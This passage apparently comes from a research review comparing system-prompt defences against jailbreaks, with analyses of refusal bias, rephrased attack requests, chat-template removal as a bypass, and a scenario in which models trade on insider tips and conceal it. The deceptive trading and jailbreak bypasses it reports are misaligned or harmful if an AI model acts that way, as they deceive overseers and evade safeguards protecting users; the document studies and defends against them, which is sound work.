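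Goal prioritisation's advantage over self-reminder in ASR was less consistent on a second set of 3,255 inputs, which covered more kinds of harm. On ChatGPT, the ASR was 2.2% with goal prioritisation and 31.3% with self-reminder. The corresponding figures were 42.9% and 45.2% on Vicuna-7B, and 7.0% and 7.2% on Llama-2-7B. The team also repeated the original test on the January 2024 versions of two OpenAI models. Goal prioritisation cut the ASR from 52.1% to 3.6% on ChatGPT and from 11.9% to 0.5% on GPT-4, so the prompt still worked after these updates.

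Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Llama-2 because the models in that family seemed to have trouble understanding it. The new version swaps the order of the examples, warns the model against being too conservative and puts the final instructions after the user's query. The Llama-2 results in the table therefore come from a different prompt than the other results.

#### Seven versions of the same prompt

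Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the exact prompt. They replaced the harmless example, replaced the harmful example, or had ChatGPT rephrase the instruction while keeping its meaning. They made each change twice, which produced six new prompts, and ran these and the original on two models. The table also includes win rates, the share of ordinary questions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

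| | ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, original prompt | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| Mean ASR, seven prompts | 4.5% | 22.5% |
| Standard deviation of ASR, in points | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| ASR, self-reminder (one text) | 28.1% | 51.6% |
| Win rate on 80 questions, original prompt | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Mean win rate, seven prompts | 84.3% | 72.2% |
| Standard deviation of win rate, in points | 5.3 | 8.5 |

The original prompt did slightly better than the average of the seven on both models, but by less than one standard deviation, so there is no sign that the headline result came from an unusually lucky wording. That average is about 13 standard deviations below the self-reminder score on ChatGPT and 5 below it on Vicuna-13B, so another prompt of the same design would very probably beat that self-reminder text on this test too. This is good evidence that the effect of goal prioritisation doesn't depend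 on one particular wording.

Removing parts of the prompt had a larger effect than rewording it. The ASR on ChatGPT was 10.8% without the two examples and 10.5% without the internal thoughts, both more than three standard deviations above the mean of the seven prompts.

The range of wordings was narrow, however. Only two of the six new prompts changed the instruction, and those two left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Because Zhang and colleagues report one standard deviation for all seven prompts, the results don't show whether the instruction or the examples caused more of the variation. The check did not include XSTest, so it also doesn't show how much over-refusal depends on the wording.

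Two models may not be enough either. The ASR varied about three times as much on Vicuna-13B as on ChatGPT, which the team attributes to ChatGPT's better instruction following. The shortened default prompt that Zheng and colleagues tested also made a large difference on Mistral but almost none on Orca 2.

### Letting software choose the text

Xie and colleagues also built a system to improve their reminder automatically, starting from their handwritten version and the five that ChatGPT had written. In each round, the system tested a reminder on 370 separate attacks, gave GPT-4 five attacks that had succeeded, and prompted it to explain the failures and then improve the reminder. The prompt listed possible reasons, such as an unclear boundary between the reminder and the query, or the wrong tone. The process ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if the ASR on these attacks fell below 5%.

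The winning reminder reduced ASR on the main test set, a decline the paper describes as substantial. It resembles the handwritten reminder, which asks only for responsible behaviour, but adds an explicit order to refuse harmful or misleading requests. The improvement may therefore come from the new instruction rather than from better phrasing of the old one.

Other methods optimise the defence text against attacks from the start. In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) optimise a defensive prefix and place it before the user's prompt. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), from Zhou and colleagues, adds a fixed suffix instead. Paraphrasing the optimised text discards the specific tokens that the search selected, so a poor result would be weak evidence against the method. A fairer test of robustness would rerun the whole search and compare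 the resulting texts.

Zheng and colleagues went further and optimised a safety prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside a model, rather than its text. Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), starts from a written prompt and adjusts its embeddings without changing the model's weights. According to *The Safety Operator* (2026), which compares DRO with a newer method, DRO bases the adjustments on the model's internal states for harmful and harmless queries, with and without the safety prompt. It reduces these states to four main dimensions, then fits a simple classifier that estimates how likely the model is to refuse.

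A prompt trained with DRO moves harmful queries towards refusal and, unlike a handwritten one, moves harmless queries away from it. In tests on eight models, Zheng and colleagues found that DRO made handwritten prompts much more protective without reducing general performance. But nobody can read or rephrase the trained prompt, and developers with only text access to a model can't use it.

### Rivals tested in one wording

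The teams put much less work into the wording of rival defences than into their own. Zhang and colleagues tried seven versions of their own prompt on two models and wrote another for Llama-2, but they list only one self-reminder text. They cite the self-reminder preprint rather than the later journal article, so they may not have had the optimised version.

Self-reminder is a common baseline, and what researchers test under that name varies considerably.

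- Zhang and colleagues kept the text on both sides of the query but changed "responsible ChatGPT" to "responsible assistant".
- Wei and colleagues put the reminder only in the system message. This is closest to the version with the first half alone, which Xie and colleagues had found weaker than the full one. On Vicuna, it reduced the ASR of the transferred GCG suffixes from 60% to 39%, compared with 4% for two refusal examples.
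- *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives the same system prompt for self-reminder as for its generic defence prompt, with nothing after the query. It also describes adding feedback on earlier responses to later prompts, which was not part of the original method.
- *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses the original text on both sides of the query. Its experiments are on diffusion language models, a different type of system, so the prompt tells a model that isn't ChatGPT to be a responsible ChatGPT. The paper states that it did not tune its baselines on the test attacks.

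These changes may be harmless, and some are sensible adaptations. But a low score for one version doesn't necessarily mean that self-reminder would score low as Xie and colleagues designed it.

The seven-prompt check gives a rough idea of how much unequal effort on wording could matter. If ASRs for different wordings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, as measured on Vicuna-13B, the lowest of seven will on average be about 8 points below the mean. If self-reminder varies by the same amount and the tested text was typical, keeping the best of seven versions would lower its ASR on Vicuna-13B from 51.6% to about 44%, still far above the 22.5% average for goal prioritisation. On the second test set, however, only 2.3 points separated the two defences on Vicuna-7B, so the same effort could easily reverse their order.

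## Experiments that vary the wording of the safety instruction

Most wording checks in the defences' own papers recorded only attack success rates. These rates fall when a prompt helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but also when it makes the model refuse more of everything. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sent the same requests to 13 models under 72 system prompts to separate these two effects. They analysed the refusals with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals.

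### More refusals or better discrimination

The theory treats a model as if it scored each request for apparent harmfulness and refused whenever the score passed a threshold. The scores of safe requests form one bell curve, and those of unsafe requests form another with a higher average. The curves overlap, so every threshold produces some errors.

Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

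d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

Discriminability, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres, and a lower value means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. A model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d' of 2 and a c of 0. If a safety prompt raises those rates to 93% and 31%, c drops to −0.5 but d' is still 2, so the model refuses more often without getting better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

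Since z is infinite for rates of 0% and 100%, researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total before calculating the rates. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses the same formulas and correction to study how well models predict their own refusals.

A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between the two measures. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether models call a software tool only when they should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The two models were about equally good at telling when the tool was needed, but they needed opposite corrections.

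The averages from Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment show what a change in criterion means in practice. Prompts that emphasised answering gave a c of 0.553, and prompts that emphasised refusing gave 0.302. Solving the formulas for the two rates gives

H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c),

where Φ is the inverse of z. With d' held at 2.35, close to the average in the experiment, the rates are as follows.

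| | c = 0.553 (Answer prompts) | c = 0.302 (Refuse prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 73.3% | 80.9% |
| Safe requests refused | 4.2% | 7.0% |

The change adds 7.6 correct refusals per 100 unsafe requests and 2.8 false refusals per 100 safe ones. If more than about 27% of requests are unsafe, it adds more correct refusals than false ones. On a service where 1% are unsafe, it adds about 36 false refusals for every correct one. A developer weighing the harm of each error might still accept that, because one harmful answer can do far more damage than one needless refusal. To refuse 80.9% of unsafe requests while refusing only 4.2% of safe ones, the model would need a d' of 2.60.

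Whether lowering the criterion helps also depends on how high it was to begin with. Dong and colleagues retrained models to be readier to use tools, without significantly changing how well they told the cases apart. This raised accuracy for models that had been too reluctant to use tools and lowered it for models that had been too ready. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since Meta's safety prompt helped Vicuna but not Llama-2-chat, which was already cautious.

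### Eight kinds of instruction on 13 models

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote prompts in eight families, each with a different priority: answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, clarifying ambiguous ones, relying on evidence, following the hierarchy of instructions, isolating untrusted sources, giving limited but safe help, and transforming text without obeying instructions inside it. Each family has three prompts at each of three levels of clarity. In the Refuse family, for example, a vague prompt is "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt tells the model to refuse requests for harmful, illegal or abusive actions. An explicit prompt with a fallback also tells it what to do in doubtful cases, such as asking one clarifying question.

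Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open-weight models on all 400 HarmBench and 450 XSTest requests in the study, a total of 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. They tested three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost. They calculated d' and c for each of the 312 combinations of model, family and clarity level, then estimated how much each factor mattered.

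They report effect sizes as partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors. The table also includes each factor's share of the total variation, calculated from their test statistics.

| Factor | Partial η², d' | Share of all variation in d' | Partial η², c | Share of all variation in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | 90.6% | .942 | 90.9% |
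| Prompt family | .080 | 0.7% | .286 | 2.2% |
| Clarity | .014 | 0.1% | .188 | 1.3% |
| Unexplained | | 8.5% | | 5.6% |

The choice of model affects both measures far more than the prompt does. Average d' ranged from 0.98 for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although part of that gap reflects the different sets of requests. Partial η² is more useful for a developer who has already chosen a model, and by that statistic the prompt family had a much larger effect on c than on d'.

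The effect on c was also more consistent. All 13 models had a lower c with Refuse prompts than with Answer prompts. Answer prompts had the highest d' at 2.46, significantly above Evidence (2.25) and Clarify (2.28) prompts. Most other differences in d' were not significant, and their direction varied between models. There was therefore no sign that the prompts that pushed hardest for refusal improved discrimination.

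The largest reported gaps, 0.25 in c and 0.21 in d', are on different scales. A change of 0.25 in c moves both z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25. If c stays fixed, a change of 0.21 in d' moves each by only about 0.1.

Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse. The average criterion (c) fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit prompts and 0.363 with explicit prompts that had a fallback. Average d' was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively, with no significant differences. Twelve of the 13 models had a lower criterion with fallback prompts than with vague ones.

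#### Replies other than compliance and refusal

Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted model replies into six types: compliance, refusal, clarification, safe help (declining the unsafe part and offering an alternative), hierarchy preservation (keeping to a higher-priority instruction) and source isolation (treating quoted or retrieved text as material rather than instructions). For this analysis, they added 2,520 items from IHEval, a test of how models handle conflicting instructions.

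| Type of reply | Share with other families | Share with the matching family |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Clarification | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Refusal | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Safe help | 2.77% | 6.75% |
| Hierarchy preservation | 1.32% | 9.12% |
| Source isolation | 0.23% | 0.96% |

Every family made the type of reply it called for more common, but none produced it every time. Even with Refuse prompts, only about a fifth of replies were refusals. Three quarters of the items for the ten open models came from IHEval, so these figures mostly describe how models handle conflicting instructions. They are a poor estimate of how often a safety prompt makes models refuse harmful requests.

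### Meaning changed along with wording

The eight families prescribe different behaviour, so the experiment mainly tests the content of an instruction rather than its wording. "Focus on giving a useful answer without unnecessary hesitation" and "Avoid helping with unsafe requests" are different instructions, not two wordings of one defence. Comparing role-oriented with task-oriented prompts has the same problem to a lesser degree.

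The levels of clarity also differ in content. None of the 24 vague prompts contains the word "refuse" or "decline". In seven of the eight families, at least one fallback prompt tells the model to refuse something. The vague Answer prompts, for instance, ask only for helpful and direct replies, while one of the fallback Answer prompts tells the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. The lower criterion may therefore come from mentioning refusal more often rather than from stating the same policy more clearly. The fallback prompts are also longer. The paper illustrates the fallback level with an instruction to refuse by default when unsure, but none of the 72 prompts contains that instruction.

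The three prompts within each combination of family and clarity come closest to a test of wording alone. They are loose paraphrases of one another. For example, the third vague Refuse prompt, after the two already quoted, is "Prioritize preventing harm over completing the task". However, Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled the replies to all three prompts before calculating d' and c, and they don't report how much the results varied between prompts. Their results therefore can't show whether two wordings of one instruction differ less in effect than two different instructions do.

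This limits how far the result for the prompt families generalises. The nine Refuse prompts lowered the criterion relative to the nine Answer prompts on every model, which is strong evidence about those 18 prompts. Testing more models or requests would not show how a tenth Refuse prompt would perform.

Attack success rates on Vicuna-13B had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points across the seven goal prioritisation prompts, which gives a rough guide to the missing spread. Suppose the refusal rate for unsafe requests varies as much between wordings within a family, and is on average 7.6 points higher for Refuse prompts than for Answer prompts, as in the worked example. A tester who picked one prompt at random from each family would then see more refusals from the Answer prompt about one time in six. With nine prompts per family, the average gap would be almost three times its standard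 error. The 5.8 points came from jailbreaks against an old model, so the true spread could easily be smaller or larger.

### How the judge counted refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth classified the replies with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the 13 models they tested. They gave it each reply without the request or the system prompt. This kept it from favouring the behaviour specified in a prompt, but also left it unable to check whether a reply was harmful.

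The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the wording of a defence. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ran one judge model with 12 prompts, and the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across six models, changes in surface phrasing alone moved the rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Gupta and Tanwisuth relied less on any single judge prompt by judging every reply with three prompts and sending most disagreements to a further panel. The three verdicts were unanimous for 75.1% of all replies but for only 62.3% of replies finally labelled as refusals, the only label that determines d' and c.

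The judging rules also don't count many safe replies as refusals. If a model declines and then offers a concrete alternative, the reply should count as safe help. When the request was unsafe, the calculation of d' and c treats that reply as a miss, just as if the model had given harmful instructions. Suppose a model declines 90 of 100 unsafe requests under each of two prompts, but adds an alternative to 10 of those replies under one prompt and to 20 under the other. The hit rates are then 80% and 70%. If false alarms stay the same, d' is 0.32 lower under the second prompt, which is more than the gap between the Answer and Evidence prompts, even though the model was equally safe under both.

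Clarifying questions cause a similar problem. A model that asks about the purpose of a suspicious request hasn't caused any harm, but its reply counts as a miss. Counting these replies as misses may explain why Clarify prompts had one of the lowest values of d'. It also means that the positive average criterion doesn't show that models are too reluctant to refuse. Dong and colleagues also note that a criterion calculated from labelled examples depends on the mix of examples, so its values on different benchmarks aren't comparable.

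A human rater checked 105 replies from the three frontier models and agreed with the final label on 72. Agreement was good for refusals (18 of 21) but poor for safe help (5 of 27). The judge had labelled six of those safe-help replies as refusals and 15 as compliance. These errors bias the comparison between prompt families because Safe Help prompts lead to more safe-help replies. The comparison between Refuse and Answer prompts is probably less affected, because neither family mainly encourages alternatives. Still, one explicit Refuse prompt includes an instruction to refuse "clearly and briefly", which should make its refusals easier for a judge to recognise.

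### Small samples and reasoning settings

The frontier results are based on very few unsafe requests. All 13 models had 28 requests in common, 8 of them unsafe, so three prompts produce at most 24 replies to unsafe requests per combination of family and clarity. If a model refused all 24 and none of the safe requests, the corrected d' would be about 4.45. Complying with one unsafe request would reduce d' by 0.5 and raise c by 0.25, the same as the average difference between Refuse and Answer prompts. The high d' of Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence that it discriminates better than a model tested on 850 requests.

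Gupta and Tanwisuth also excluded replies that were empty because a provider had blocked them. That is reasonable for a study of what models write, but a user would experience a blocked request as a refusal. Excluding these replies could understate how protective a frontier service is.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on the frontier models. With only the ten open models, partial η² for prompt family was .063 for d' and .360 for c. With all 13 models on the 28 shared requests, the values were .060 and .215. In both analyses, clarity significantly affected c but not d'.

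Reasoning settings varied between models, and the study did not test the same model with reasoning on and off. Gupta and Tanwisuth switched off the thinking mode of Qwen-3.6-35B and set the three frontier models to low effort with a limit of 4,096 output tokens. The open models had a limit of 512. The lower limit is a particular concern for the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which learned to write long reasoning before they answer. Some of their replies may have ended before reaching an answer, and a judge would be unlikely to recognise unfinished reasoning as a refusal. These two models had the lowest values of d', 0.98 and 1.18, so the token limit could account for part of the gap between models.

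### The same measures for other safety prompts

Other researchers have reported how often models refuse safe and unsafe requests with and without a safety prompt, which is enough to calculate d' and c. The results below cover three models. Two come from experiments by Zheng and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues, and the third is a base model in *PsychoSafe* (2026), which tested a system prompt for psychologically informed refusals. The calculations use the published percentages without a correction.

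| Model and prompt | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5, no prompt | 79% | 1% | 3.13 | 0.76 |
| Vicuna v1.5, Meta's prompt | 95% | 8% | 3.05 | −0.12 |
| Vicuna v1.5, Mistral's prompt | 98% | 6% | 3.61 | −0.25 |
| PsychoSafe base model, before | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| PsychoSafe base model, with its prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| Mistral-7B, no prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.69 | 1.57 |
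| Mistral-7B, guardrail prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.46 | 0.08 |

In every case the prompt moved c substantially. With Meta's prompt on Vicuna, d' hardly changed, which agrees with what Zheng and colleagues saw in the models' internal states. The increase in the PsychoSafe test is smaller than its standard error of about 0.19, so it could easily be due to chance. These results support the view that safety prompts mainly make models more willing to refuse.

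Mistral-7B may be an exception, because its d' increased by almost 0.8. But the estimate without the prompt is fragile, because the model refused only two of the 250 safe requests (0.8%). If it had refused none, the standard correction would have given a d' of about 2.2 instead of 1.7.

The increase could also come from the formulas' assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. If the unsafe requests in XSTest are more alike in apparent harmfulness than the safe ones, their curve is narrower. Moving the threshold then changes z(H) by more than z(FA), and the calculated d' rises although the curves haven't moved. Two pairs of rates aren't enough to distinguish this from a real improvement. Gupta and Tanwisuth make the same assumption when they draw a curve for each model, and they describe the curves as summaries of behaviour.

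Vicuna's results with Mistral's and Meta's official prompts show why the exact text still matters. With Mistral's prompt, Vicuna refused three more of every 100 harmful questions and two fewer of every 100 harmless ones than with Meta's, which raised d' by 0.56. Because these differences in refusals are small, a different set of questions could shrink the gap in d'. The advantage also did not carry over to either version of Mistral's own 7B model, where harmful compliance was higher with Mistral's prompt than with Meta's (31% against 20% on the first version, and 5% against 0% on the second).

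### Rewording an instruction while keeping its meaning

Experiments that claim to vary wording often change the meaning too. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models as agents with access to sensitive data and found that "prompt wording" changed the rate of safe tool use by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. One of its three prompts tells the model to verify that each action is authorised, another tells it to use all available tools, and the third adds neither instruction. The results show how much opposing instructions can matter, but they give little evidence about the effect of paraphrasing a safety prompt.

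*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) made smaller changes to a rule for agents. OpenAI's GPT-OSS followed the rule in every run with each of seven verbs of obligation. Qwen 3.5 complied less often only when the rule said "encouraged" and had no enforcement, and it still complied in 64% of those runs. That verb arguably makes the rule optional, so Qwen may have read it correctly. Changing the name of the financial consequence had a larger effect on some models. At a medium penalty, a Gemini model complied 36 percentage points less often when the rule called the payment a "charge" instead of a "fine". That is a difference of nine runs out of 25 per version, and it was one of the largest among many comparisons, so a repeat would probably find a smaller gap. Both effects were greatest where the decision was already close, and a small shift in a threshold would produce the same pattern.

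Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then rephrased the question in five ways. Nearly all the models remained reluctant to say yes. But when the researchers reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, they found that four of 16 models mainly preferred the word "No". The apparent caution of those four came from the answer format. The experiment tested decisions about tools, so it doesn't show how stable refusals are, but it shows that several paraphrases can produce the same result and still share a flaw.

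The closest test of rewording part of a safety system is in *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its defence uses one model to restate disguised requests in plain language and a separate classifier to block harmful ones. The study tested three rewordings of the restating instruction. Only one caught more attacks than the original, and it also added 24 percentage points to the share of harmless requests blocked. Each of the other two caught fewer attacks and blocked more harmless requests than at least one other wording. The effects may differ in size for a safety prompt, which has no separate classifier behind it.

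## Experiments that change the test request, the chat template or the placement

The same safety prompt can have a different effect when a tester rephrases the harmful request, uses another chat template, or moves the safety text from the system message into the user's turn. Most researchers who studied these changes did not add a defence. Their results still matter for comparing defences, because a defence's benefit is the difference from the undefended score, which can change a lot.

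### One scenario in 200 wordings

In November 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published a scenario in which a language model trades stocks for a company at risk of bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy about insider trading. GPT-4 often made the trade and hid the reason when questioned.

Libert and Henselmans (2026), in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, wrote 200 variants of this scenario for the Aithos Foundation. They call the scenario a safety prompt, but it is a test request, not a defence. Fifty were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran each variant 100 times on every model and recorded the violation rate, the share of runs in which the model committed insider trading.

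Claude Sonnet 4 never did so with any variant. Qwen 3's rate was close to zero with much shorter variants, about 31% with the published text, similar with variants of about the same length, and near zero again with much longer ones. Llama 3.3's rate was about 1% with much shorter variants and over 85% with the published text. With variants of similar length, its average rate was lower than with the published text, but the rate differed widely between variants. Llama 3.3's results on much longer variants are unclear because Libert and Henselmans describe them as near-perfect refusal in one passage and as high and erratic violation rates in another.

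Libert and Henselmans suggest that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 may have seen the scenario in training, which made them more likely to misbehave on it. Both models have training data from after its publication. But some older models, including Claude Haiku 3, also had their highest violation rates near the published text, and Haiku 3's training data should predate it. For the older models, they propose that the scenario's particular length, structure and framing happen to encourage violations. That could explain the newer models' results too. Qwen 3 also did about as badly on unpublished variants of similar length, although these may share enough phrases with the original that training on it could still explain the result.

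A simpler explanation is that researchers tend to publish scenarios that produce the behaviour they want to study, and this one worked on GPT-4. If other models respond to similar cues, most rewordings will work less well than the original, whether or not the original was in those models' training data.

Length could also matter, partly because a much shorter text has to leave something out. Scheurer and colleagues found that changing the pressure on the model changed the violation rate, so short variants that lost some of the pressure would be easier to refuse. Llama 2's results fit this, since its rate rose with length and the published text did not stand out. Length alone can't easily explain why Qwen 3's rate fell again for the longest texts. Exposure in training remains a possible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one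 with the published scenario and one without.

An earlier Aithos experiment made much smaller changes. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) compared the original with 36 variants, running each 300 times on seven models. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently refused to trade on the tip. Llama 3.3 was the least stable, and changing only the company's name had a large effect on it.

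| Company name | Llama 3.3 violation rate |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| WhiteStone Inc (original) | 77.3% |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |

Neither length nor pressure can explain these gaps. Chance can't explain them either, because with 300 runs, each rate has a standard error of less than 3 percentage points. The version with Phoenix had a higher rate than the published one, so an exact match with the published text isn't necessary for a high rate.

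The four rates have a standard deviation of 21 points. A tester who ran the Meridian version 1,200 times would get a precise estimate for that name, but the estimate would be 22 points below the average of the four. Spreading the same 1,200 runs across all four names would give a much better estimate of how the model behaves in this kind of situation.

The wording of the test request also affects how much a defence can improve the score. Suppose a safety prompt moves the model's refusal threshold by one standard deviation, in the terms of signal detection theory. It would cut a violation rate of 85% to 51%, 31% to 7%, and 1% to less than 0.1%. The same prompt would appear to reduce violations by 34, 24 or about 1 percentage points, depending on which wording the tester had picked.

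### Rewording requests that a model has refused

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested whether two older OpenAI models still refuse requests after they are reworded. Heverin began with requests for malicious material, such as ransomware notes and malware code, and kept only those the model refused. Each request then got 25 rewordings of five kinds, which included giving the model a role, making the request hypothetical and changing how much detail it asked for. Heverin sorted the replies by hand.

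| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 65 | 66 |
| Replies to reworded requests | 1,625 | 1,649 |
| Refusal | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Partial compliance | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Full compliance | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Original requests with at least one partial or full compliance | 27.7% | 31.8% |

The figures in the last row are compatible with refusal rates of about 95%, because each model had 25 chances to fail on each request. If every reworded request had the same independent chance of getting past GPT-4o, about 67% of the original requests would have had at least one failure. The actual figure was about 28%, because all 71 failures came from 18 of the 65 requests, an average of about four failures in 25 attempts for each of those 18. GPT-4.1's 87 failures were similarly concentrated in 21 requests.

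The kind of material requested mattered more than the kind of rewording. GPT-4o failed to refuse 16.0% of requests for ransomware text, and GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 24.0%. Neither model complied, even partially, with any request for malware code. The kind of rewording was only weakly associated with the outcome (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.09 for both models). A test set with more requests for ransomware text would therefore make the same model look less safe and give a defence more failures to prevent.

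Heverin concludes that tests with a single wording overestimate safety. That is partly a result of the design. The experiment included only requests that the model had refused, so the model's behaviour could change only towards compliance. Heverin also doesn't report rerunning the unchanged requests, so some failures may come from randomness in the model's output rather than the new wording. Some rewordings asked only for general or non-operational descriptions, which are milder requests that may sometimes be reasonable to answer.

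### Why the chat template affects refusals

Developers train each chat model with a particular template, so the model learns to refuse harmful messages in that format. Without the template's markers, the input looks more like ordinary text, and the model may continue it instead of replying as an assistant.

The end of the template may be especially important. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gives evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Those tokens come directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a missing or unfamiliar marker could disturb the tokens where a refusal normally begins.

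The model may still recognise harmful requests when the template changes. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) analysed how models' internal layers separate harmful from normal questions, and found that switching from a generic instruction format to each model's own template made little difference. The template may therefore mainly affect whether the model refuses a request it recognises as harmful, which would be a change in criterion more than in discriminability. However, the analysis covered only internal states, so behaviour could still change a lot.

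Further training can also tie behaviour to a format. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models to imitate larger ones on ordinary instructions. They trained with either the chat template or plain text, and always tested with the template. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, a small Gemma 2 model's ASR rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training with the template, but only to 19.2% after training with plain text. The rise after plain-text training wasn't always so small. A small Llama model's ASR on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 29.8% with plain text and to 39.8% with the template.

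### How much the template changes the score

Three studies each sent a set of harmful requests to models with and without the chat markers. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used AdvBench. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct requests from four categories that models often fail on after further training. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) used 210 harmful questions.

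| Model | Requests | ASR without chat markers | ASR with the model's own template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AdvBench | 40.4% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | AdvBench | 55.6% | 22.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | AdvBench | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AdvBench | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | DirectHarm4 | 11.75% | 2.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 210 questions | 32.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 210 questions | 24.3% | 42.4% |

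In six of the seven rows, the model was safer with its own template. The gaps are as large as those researchers often report for defences. Attackers who control the template can exploit this dependence, but a tester can also trigger it by mistake.

Qwen3-4B is the exception, and the judge may be part of the reason. Kim and colleagues counted a response as a success if the judge gave it any harmfulness score above zero, even for minor concerns. They note that Qwen3-4B tends to reinterpret harmful requests safely instead of refusing them. With the template, it may have written more replies that discussed the topic and received a low but nonzero score. They don't report this comparison with a stricter threshold, so this explanation is a guess.

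The choice of judge matters more without a template. The AdvBench figures come from a safety classifier, which gave Vicuna an ASR of 40.4% without markers. When Jiang and colleagues instead counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, the ASR was 90.6%. A model without its usual template can produce nonsense, which this method counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. In an example from *TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B repeated a meaningless phrase when given a harmful question without a template.

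Using another model's template can also lower the ASR. Mistral's fell from 22.9% to 4.6% with Vicuna's template and to 9.0% with ChatML, an OpenAI format. This doesn't show that the wrong template is a good defence, because Jiang and colleagues did not send harmless requests in this comparison. Mistral may have refused more requests of every kind or given less useful answers.

#### Mistaking a template effect for a defence

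Lyu and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on DirectHarm4 with Meta's safety prompt in the system message. The prompt lowered ASR to 0% from the correct baseline of 2.75%. If a tester had left the chat markers out of the baseline but included them with the defence, the prompt would have appeared to lower ASR by 11.75 points, and more than three quarters of that drop would have come from the template. On AdvBench, ASR under the same judge was 0.19% both with and without the markers, so neither the mistake nor the benefit of the defence would have been visible there.

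Such mistakes are easy to make because developers often document their templates poorly. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) covers eight openly available models, and the papers that introduced four of them don't describe the training template. The interface can also introduce a mismatch. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that text-completion interfaces, which continue a text supplied by the user, create additional safety risks in commercial models. A tester who uses such an interface for one model and a chat interface for another would be comparing the interfaces as well as the models.

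A baseline that looks empty may also contain text. Shen and colleagues show that the Qwen2.5-7B template includes a default system message describing the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. A safety prompt in the system message normally replaces this text, so some of the difference from the baseline may come from removing the role description. Adding the safety prompt after the default text would avoid this but would test a slightly different defence.

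### Where the safety text goes

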